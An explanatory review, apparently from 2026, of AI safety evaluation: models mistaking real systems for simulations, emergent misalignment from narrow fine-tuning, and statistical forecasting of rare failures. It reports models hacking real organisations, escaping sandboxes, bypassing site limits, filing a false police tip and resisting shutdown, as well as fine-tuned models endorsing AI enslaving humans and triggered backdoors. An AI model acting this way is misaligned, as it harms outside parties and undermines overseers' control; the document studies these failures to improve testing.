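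GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of the runs on these scenarios, which the two earlier models never did. The only reply it got was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this message as approval, sometimes after noting that it was automated. A tester who counted only the requests for permission would have thought GPT-6 Astra the most careful of the three models.

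The main doubt about these results concerns evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is being tested or reasons about whether it is. GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes gave simulation as a reason to go ahead, so it might behave better on real systems. But it also attacked targets it had described as probably real.

Souly and colleagues tested a limited number of scenarios for one specific kind of misbehaviour, and they write that they are "very unlikely to have discovered all forms of relevant undesirable behaviour".

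### Real systems mistaken for simulations

Real incidents prompted that study. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. It found a fourth in August. All four happened during hacking exercises built by one outside partner. The models read in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

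In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets because they took them to be part of a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the runs with the evidence changed. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real had little effect on what Claude Mythos 5 did until it became unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards believing in a simulation, and that the model had been reckless in pursuing its task.

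Claude Opus 4.7 had made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was within the scope of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was real made almost no difference (67%). Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining actions involved only reading. When a note from the operator prohibited access, the model no longer acted against the company at all. As with GPT-6 Astra, stating the limit explicitly worked far better than leaving the model to infer it.

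The three July incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of those reviewed. Anthropic later simulated the conditions with a task that had no permitted solution, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The simulation probably exaggerates the risk, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour and because models that suspected they were in a simulation were right. Even so, a behaviour that is very rare on average can be common under particular conditions, and accurately predicting its rate in ordinary runs would not identify those conditions.

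Anthropic acknowledges that its tests before release did not predict the incidents. None of them combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. The tests also did not show how important one training decision was. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on early versions of the tasks about respecting limits. The version trained without those tasks scored slightly worse on the safety tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because its staff found it more usable, and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

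Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5, but the improvement was uneven. The table compares the hacking exercise with ordinary coding tasks that a model couldn't finish without pushing at the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it was meant to stay inside. The figures are percentages of runs.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
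|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Mythos 5.1, the most capable of these models, never tried to leave the sandbox, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking exercises. Sonnet 4.6 was the worst in the sandbox and about average in the hacking exercises. Anthropic warns that the models' exact ranking depends on details of its automated tester, but differences this large suggest that good behaviour in one setting is a poor predictor of good behaviour in the other. The table also shows that attempts to leave the sandbox mostly fell from one generation to the next, which is evidence against stronger models always being less safe.

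### Milder cases on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious behaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and got round limits on one of their own tools. The company says the cases it knows of had minimal real-world impact.

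According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributes most of this to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. One exception was an unreleased model that submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it.

In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. The model followed these rules, but a model that had learned the reason for them, presumably to avoid affecting anyone outside the test, would not have sent the tip.

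The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic didn't discover it for more than two months. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials responded by requiring AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but it also makes tests of Claude's online behaviour depend on how realistically the company can simulate websites and tools.

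## How narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour in unrelated contexts

Companies often fine-tune a model for one job after its developer has evaluated it. The extra training sometimes changes the model's behaviour on subjects that the new data never mentions, even though companies generally expect it to affect little beyond that job. When this happens, the earlier test results may no longer hold.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated topics. It is related to the transfer that lets a model trained on many tasks carry out new ones.

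### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026, expanding a February 2025 report), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests.

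After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, the model unexpectedly began to give harmful answers to some harmless questions unrelated to code. It sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous or illegal advice, or praised Nazi ideology. The researchers used another language model to score the answers for harm and filter out incoherent ones. On eight chosen questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

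The researchers trained comparison models to find the cause. One learned from secure code and did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Another learned from the same insecure code, but with requests that asked for flaws, for example to use in teaching, and it did not become broadly misaligned either. This comparison is the most informative because the answers were identical and only their apparent purpose differed. A third model, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so but showed no comparable misbehaviour on ordinary questions. The insecure-code model misbehaved on ordinary questions but usually still refused openly harmful requests.

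Fine-tuning on data that contains no code can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed the instruction to be evil from the resulting data. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Models fine-tuned on them also gave misaligned answers, most often when the question was formatted like the training data. Similarly, asking for answers inside a Python template raised the rate of misaligned answers for every model fine-tuned on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

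The 20% figure is a poor guide to how the model would behave on ordinary questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions because those questions had already produced interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

### Are larger models more susceptible?

Betley and colleagues found almost no misaligned answers from weaker models, but about 50% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, which suggests that the problem grows with ability. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this more widely, with GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each open model twice on secure code and twice on insecure code, then had it complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. They counted only the difference between the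 secure and insecure versions as emergent misalignment, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety a little.

Only two of the 12 open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed a significant difference both times. Three others showed it once. Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The calculation also relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size.

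*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., November 2026) reported no clear relationship between model size and how much behaviour changed, across eight open models and 13 sets of training data. A 14-billion-parameter model changed most, and a 27-billion-parameter model hardly changed. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because the largest model had 70 billion parameters, well below the range where Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect.

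The 27-billion-parameter model may not be especially robust either. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and because of the model's unusual design, these weights applied to the attention step in only 16 of its 64 layers. Large models should therefore be tested carefully because of their size, but a small model could still be badly affected.

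### Outdated bird names

Narrow training can also have broad effects when nothing in the data is harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples. In each one, the user asked for a species of bird and the assistant gave a 19th-century name that is no longer used. Afterwards the model often answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said there were 38 US states, which was true only between 1876 and 1889.

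The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning favours a broader character or setting that would account for the data. A modern assistant would almost never give one archaic bird name after another, while a 19th-century speaker would. But the data fit equally well with an assistant that is old-fashioned about birds and modern about everything else. Betley, Cocola and colleagues put the choice in Bayesian terms. Writing $D$ for the data, "era" for the broad pattern and "birds" for the narrow one, the comparison is

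$$\frac{P(\text{era}\mid D)}{P(\text{birds}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{era})}{P(D\mid\text{birds})}\times\frac{P(\text{era})}{P(\text{birds})}$$

The first ratio on the right is about 1 because both patterns predict the old names about equally well. The outcome therefore depends on the second ratio, which compares how readily the model would adopt each pattern before fine-tuning. Pretraining text includes many 19th-century speakers, but presumably none who speak that way only when asked about birds. A short round of fine-tuning probably selects among patterns the model already has, so the model adopts the broad one.

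"Character" is a loose term here, and could refer to a set of habits with nothing in common except the period they come from. Betley, Cocola and colleagues also say that they are explaining results they had already seen, and that they have no general theory of which broad change a given dataset will cause.

### Does the model take on a character?

The same explanation would apply to insecure code. An assistant is behaving maliciously if it hides security flaws from someone who wanted working code, but not if it supplies them for a lesson. Only training on the first behaviour caused broad misalignment. Researchers at OpenAI found that training on insecure code strengthened some of a model's internal features, including one they called a "toxic persona", which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other researchers changed the amount of misalignment by adding or subtracting such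 features.

Base models can become misaligned in this way too. Betley and colleagues showed this by putting their questions inside a small web program, because the base model answered everything with code. So the effect doesn't depend on earlier safety training, as one would expect if the characters come from pretraining.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the character account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they ran models on the planned training prompts and on 822 questions from real users. They recorded the models' activations (the numbers a model computes partway through its layers) and measured how far each question's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over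 12 combinations of model and data.

They argue that a model that had become evil in general should not show this pattern. When they instructed four models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08. Format also mattered, since rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average even though the content stayed the same.

These results are good evidence against a wholesale switch to an evil character. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a character comes out more strongly in contexts that resemble its training, which would also fit the number sequences. The comparison with instructed models is also uneven, since a standing instruction to be evil applies equally to every question. For one of the four models, the instruction produced as strong a correlation as fine-tuning did. The −0.73 correlation overstates how well distance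 predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer that worked best.

There is stronger evidence against the idea that all misaligned models share one internal "evil" direction. Removing a direction extracted from a model trained on bad medical advice cut that model's misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing one extracted from an insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%. The two models did not learn the same thing, so a detector built from one case of emergent misalignment may miss another.

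### Which questions will draw bad answers?

A question's distance from the training data can be measured before fine-tuning, so a developer could use it to choose which questions to test. The distances would rank the questions but not show how often the model would fail on them. Adding a random token or two to the end of a question also changed how harmful the answers were, sometimes greatly, and distance barely predicted those changes.

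In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to predict scores for individual questions. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code, sampled at least 50 answers to each question, and scored the answers for harmlessness from 0 to 100. They then fitted a simple linear model to predict each question's average score from the activations the question produced before the narrow fine-tuning.

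The activations accounted for 22% to 52% of the variation between questions. Always guessing the average score gave a typical error of 24 to 27 points, and predicting from the activations reduced this by about 3 to 8 points. The remaining error of 16 to 21 points is large when deciding whether one particular question is safe.

The procedure is also not quite a forecast, because the linear model learned from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. A developer would have to fine-tune the model and grade some of its answers before using the procedure. It does show that part of the unevenness comes from how the original model represents each question, though the fine-tuning data matter too.

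### How much will behaviour change?

A method from February 2026 avoids fine-tuning altogether. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run the original model on the proposed training data and average the activations at the last token of each example. They then add this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

$$\tilde a^{(l)}=a^{(l)}+\alpha\,h^{(l)}$$

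Here $a^{(l)}$ is the model's normal activation at layer $l$, $h^{(l)}$ is the average activation on the training data, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the activation is altered. If the altered model gives more unsafe answers, the method predicts that training will have the same effect. The method takes roughly a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from Qwen3-14B on a set of attack prompts. None of the instruction data contained anything harmful.

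| Training data | Before training | Forecast | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, no safety topics | 40.75 | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Instructions, some safety topics | 40.75 | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Secure code | 40.75 | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Insecure code | 40.75 | 44.85 | 45.40 |

All four forecasts were in the right direction, which is useful when the data look innocent, but their sizes were much less accurate. In the first row, the method forecast a rise of 11.35 points and the actual rise was 4.10, so a forecast of no change would have been closer. Over the four rows, the method's forecasts missed by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.2 for forecasts of no change.

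Even that small advantage is doubtful, because Wang and colleagues tried different values of $\alpha$ and reported the best result, and in real use nobody would know which value was best. In a separate test of the model's favourite places, they forecast that a dataset would raise its preference for New York City from 75.8% to 83.0%, but training on it cut the preference to 3.4%.

### Can anyone predict the effect by reading the data?

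*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on given data will noticeably increase one of 16 known kinds of failure, such as deception or flattery. Leading language models did poorly when simply asked these questions, with discrimination scores from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

A more structured forecaster scored 0.801. It has one language model inspect the data and another rate how strongly and broadly the data push towards misbehaviour. A small statistical model combines those ratings with how often the particular failure being forecast usually appears and how often the target model already showed it. Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on datasets it had not seen and on five models stronger than any it had learned from, which is close to the situation a developer would face. About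 22% of the failures in the test appeared, so always forecasting 22% would have given an average squared error of about 0.17. The forecaster's error was 0.134, a moderate improvement.

Chen and colleagues measured failures by how often a model picked the one bad option in a multiple-choice question, which may not match how the model behaves in conversation. When they used the forecaster to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data, models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in long simulated conversations.

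Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) gave people a similar task in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Machine-learning researchers read samples from ordinary-looking datasets and guessed which of eight behaviours each dataset would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

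The 86% figure overstates how well the language model predicts, because about 67% of the datasets made models resist being shut down. Giving that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. On a stricter measure, the language model named the behaviour that each dataset was designed to cause in 57% of trials and the researchers did so in 21%, where chance is 12.5%. The datasets were harder to predict than typical ones, since Ye and colleagues had searched for side effects that are difficult to foresee.

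Ye and colleagues found that 72% of the datasets caused the same side effects in all five other models they trained, so it makes sense to look for warning signs in the data. But the figure fell to 53% for the most surprising datasets, and some effects disappeared when they trained the same model again.

Both studies supplied the list of possible behaviours. Before the bird-name experiment, probably no one would have put "answers as if it were the 19th century" on such a list.

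### Disagreement over how to measure it

Researchers disagree about how to measure emergent misalignment, which limits how well anyone can forecast it. Most studies ask a handful of open questions, have a language model score each answer, and count answers that score below some threshold as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues, who rescored identical answers with different judges and thresholds and got substantially different rates of misalignment. Automated judges also agree only partly with people. When Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, the correlation with their automated judge was 0.60.

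Fine-tuning can also make a model less able, and this can look like misalignment. A model that has forgotten some medicine may give dangerous advice without any change in what it tends to do. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested knowledge, maths and instruction following alongside eight kinds of misbehaviour. They also left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data, and for 12 of the 13 datasets they trained a matching model on good answers to the same prompts. They express each change as a share of the room left for getting worse:

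$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the rate of the behaviour. A rise from 20% to 40% gives 0.25, but so does a rise from 60% to 70%. Large values for deception, which was already common by their measure before fine-tuning, can therefore reflect fairly small increases.

The model that changed most, Ministral 3 14B, had an average $\Delta$ of 0.565 and lost 6.7 percentage points on the ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability. But lost ability can't explain everything, because Gemma 3 4B lost 5.9 points and had a $\Delta$ of only 0.217, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 1.7 points and had a $\Delta$ of 0.306.

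Domingues and colleagues also put the original eight questions to all 104 fine-tuned models. The rates from those questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the average change, so the older method is a reasonable guide to the overall amount of misalignment. It is much worse at detecting which behaviours changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The insecure-code models averaged zero on the original questions, but their discrimination measure had risen by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may come from chance in training.

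Surface features of the data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to such features. Earlier work had suggested that a little training on good examples quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

Several teams have reproduced the effect with different models and data, so it is well established. The percentage reported in any single study is much less certain, and comparing percentages from two studies is rarely meaningful unless they used the same questions, judge and threshold.

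### Models modified after they were evaluated

Suppose the airline fine-tunes an evaluated model on old customer chats, and in many of them staff wrongly told people they weren't owed a refund. The model might learn only this error, but the data could also be consistent with an assistant that misleads customers whenever it saves money. If the original model had passed 3,000 tests without a failure, the 0.1% upper bound would apply only to that model. The airline would have to run the tests again on the fine-tuned model to get a bound for it.

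Repeating only the old tests might not be enough. Tests made up of harmful requests might not reveal the change, because the insecure-code model still refused most such requests. The airline should also ask ordinary questions on unrelated subjects, including some laid out like its customer chats, where a change is most likely to show. It would help to train a second copy on corrected chats, since a difference between the two copies would suggest that the bad answers caused the change, rather than fine-tuning in general. This comparison matters because, in Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on secure code raised the rate of unsafe answers more than training on insecure code did.

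Stopping fine-tuning earlier may prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their open models during fine-tuning and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. For GPT-4o, where they could not save copies, training with 3% of the usual step size removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had been more pessimistic about early stopping because they had seen the coding skill keep improving after misalignment appeared.

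The two findings are compatible, because a model can have learned most of a task and still be improving. But early stopping worked less well with reckless medical advice, where all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained became misaligned by their measure, and none had learned 90% of the task before that happened. To choose a safe stopping point, a developer also needs a test that detects the particular change. Betley and colleagues trained some models that were misaligned only when the request contained a trigger, such as a specific word, and a test without the trigger would have missed the misalignment at every stage of training.

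## Estimating the rate of failures too rare to appear in tests

Rare failures can escape testing even without a hidden trigger. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that at this volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur thousands of times a day. A developer who ran 3,000 tests would have a 99.7% chance of missing it, and would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

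Running 3,000 tests without a failure puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but that bound doesn't account for how likely the model was to fail on each query. Two queries may both get safe answers even though the chance of a harmful answer was 1 in 100 for one and 1 in a trillion for the other. Several recent methods use these probabilities to estimate the rate of failures that nobody has seen yet.

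### Elicitation probability

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a sampled answer to it shows a specified behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, bases its method on this probability. The direct way to measure it is to sample many answers to the same query and count those that show the behaviour. Another way is to choose one specific harmful sentence and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. This takes much less computation, because it needs only one pass through the model, and it can detect probabilities far too small to find by sampling. However, it misses every other way of giving the same harmful information.

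Let $Q(n)$ be the threshold such that one query in $n$ has a higher elicitation probability. With 1,000 test queries, a developer can estimate $Q(1{,}000)$ from the query with the highest elicitation probability. The developer wants $Q(1{,}000{,}000)$ and has to extrapolate to estimate it.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues first turn each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, using natural logarithms:

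$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

The inner part, $-\log p$, is 9.2 when $p$ is 0.0001 and falls to 0 as $p$ approaches 1. The outer logarithm maps this range onto the whole number line, with riskier queries scoring higher. A straight line through the scores therefore never predicts a probability above 1, however far it extends.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that, among the highest scores,

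$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $a$ is negative. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. For a wide range of distributions, the largest draw follows one of three types of curve. Jones and colleagues expect the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which

$$S(\psi)=1-e^{-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}}\approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

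when $\psi$ is large. Here $\mu$ sets the position of the curve and $\beta$ its width, so $a=-1/\beta$ and $b=\mu/\beta$. They chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with the way a model's loss falls during pretraining. That makes the straight line a reasonable guess, and only data can show whether it holds for a given model and behaviour.

If one query in $n$ scores above $\psi_n$, then $S(\psi_n)=1/n$. Substituting this into the line gives

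$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

(The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign before $b$, which doesn't follow from the step before it.) Reversing the transformation gives the forecast:

$$-\log Q(n)=e^{-\psi_n}=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Every tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by $10^{1/a}$, which is less than 1 because $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues find $a$ and $b$ by using least squares to fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

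Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has 0.001. The negative logarithm has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a factor of 0.75, so $a$ is about −8. Continuing the pattern gives these forecasts:

| Queries, $n$ | $-\log Q(n)$ | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
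| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

Without the second logarithm, the forecast could exceed 100%. Assuming that the probability keeps rising tenfold would give a forecast of 100% for the worst query in a million and 1,000% for the worst in ten million.

The worst of the million queries has a 5.4% chance of failure, and many others are nearly as risky. If people asked each of the million queries once, the riskiest 10,000 would produce about five failures on average, so at least one failure would be almost certain. In the original test, asking each of the 1,000 queries once would have had at most about a 10% chance of producing any failure.

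### How accurate the forecasts were

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by drawing both from the same pool. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances, a model without the usual safety training wrote about 100,000 queries meant to extract the answer. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these as the test set and between 10,000 and 90,000 others as the simulated deployment. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

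The log-normal method, included for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set and estimates the extremes from that curve. The table gives the average error of each method in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
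| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, asking each query once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal method did worse because most of its data are ordinary queries, which provide little information about the extremes. It also made the more dangerous error, underestimating the worst query, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

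An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, is less serious than it seems, because many of the true probabilities were tiny, some below 1 in $10^{20}$, and confusing 1 in $10^{20}$ with 1 in $10^{22}$ has no practical consequences. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. Anthropic's summary of *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* reports a higher figure, 86%, for forecasts from about 900 queries to 90,000.

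A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku is more informative because it measured elicitation probabilities by sampling real answers and checking them for a key piece of harmful information. The method used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query among up to 10,000, and was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst was off by a factor of about 3. When the worst query's probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the simulated deployment, the method predicted the change three times out of four.

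Jones and colleagues also tested the tail method in a setting closer to ordinary use. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The tail method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. A developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test set has yet made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 for the tail method and 0.18 for the log-normal method.

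All of these extrapolations cover at most about a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 tests to one day of ChatGPT's traffic would take a factor of more than a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, since it is only a little further on a logarithmic plot, but nobody has checked. Their simulated deployments were also unusually uniform, because the same model wrote every query about a given substance from the same instructions. Real users vary much more, so these errors are probably smaller than a developer would see in practice.

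### Rare queries and rare outputs

A one-in-a-million failure rate may mean that one query in a million fails every time, or that every query fails once in a million attempts. To observe a failure, the developer has to find the dangerous query in the first case, but can use any query in the second if they sample a great many answers to it.

Jones and colleagues mainly address the first problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. The requests were worded plainly, without the tricks people use to get past safety training. Five small open models answered each request 10,000 times. The table shows the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

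| Model | One answer, always taking the likeliest token | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Some of this increase may come from grading errors. A language model judged all 10,000 answers to each request. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 on average, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the tested model had never given one. The result for Olmo shows that the judge was much more accurate than that on Olmo's answers, but other models' refusals may be easier to misread. The large differences between models are more convincing than any single percentage.

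### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling, a standard technique that samples from a source where the rare event is common, then corrects for the difference. They sample from an unsafe version of the same model, which they make by partly removing the pattern of internal activations associated with refusing. This requires no further training.

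The estimate for a query $c$ is

$$\hat p(c)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i\mid c)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are answers from the unsafe version, $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, and the fraction compares how likely the original and unsafe models are to give that answer. Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully 20% of the time and is 2,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those answers. Out of 500 samples, about 100 are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The estimate is 0.05/500, or 0.0001. Sampling the original model 500 times would have shown no failure at all about 95% of the time.

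Real answers have different weights, and the estimate becomes unreliable if a few answers have most of the total weight. This happens when the unsafe version misbehaves in ways the original rarely would. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the unsafe version close to the original. They blend the two models' token probabilities, or let the unsafe version write only the beginning of an answer and the original finish it. They use a tenth of the queries to choose the best settings.

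The method matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because 10,000 samples contain only about one failure when the rate is 1 in 10,000, and the researchers left out queries where ordinary sampling found no failures. Some estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which ordinary sampling couldn't confirm. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

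Other researchers have proposed different ways to save samples:

- Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend a model with its unsafe version in varying proportions, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the unblended original. With up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, this was equally good at picking out the requests that a 4-billion-parameter model would eventually comply with. Picking out those requests is easier than estimating their exact rates.
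- Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. They pause it partway through its answers, copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the original's weight, so the estimate is right on average however well or badly they choose what to copy. A poor choice only makes it noisier.
- *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from physics, and used 8 million generations to study outputs with an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion. Its experiments measured the readability of children's stories from a small model, so they show that such extremes are within reach but not yet for safety failures.

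### A precise estimate for one wording

An elicitation probability, even an accurate one, applies only to the exact query. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. When Phi-4 was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million, but it was 19% for one rewrite with nearly the same meaning.

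Ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern. When the researchers sampled 100 answers per request, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests, and to 31% when each was replaced by its worst rewrite. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 11% and 61%. An output that is very rare for one wording can therefore be common for another, so a developer needs estimates for many queries to predict behavior in deployment.

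Angell and colleagues took this step too. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

Estimates of $F$ from 30% of the rewritten requests predicted the risk for the other 70% well. But the rewrites were split at random, so practically every original request had rewrites in both groups. The result shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings of familiar requests, but doesn't show whether they carry over to new requests.

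### Why the forecasts can be too high or too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026; earlier titled *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*) analyses the tail method's errors mathematically and finds that the method tends to overpredict even when the scores follow a perfectly straight line. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but chance sometimes puts a one-in-10,000 query in the test set. On a logarithmic scale, test sets whose highest score is rarer than one in 1,000 outweigh those whose highest score is more common, so the fitted line rises too steeply.

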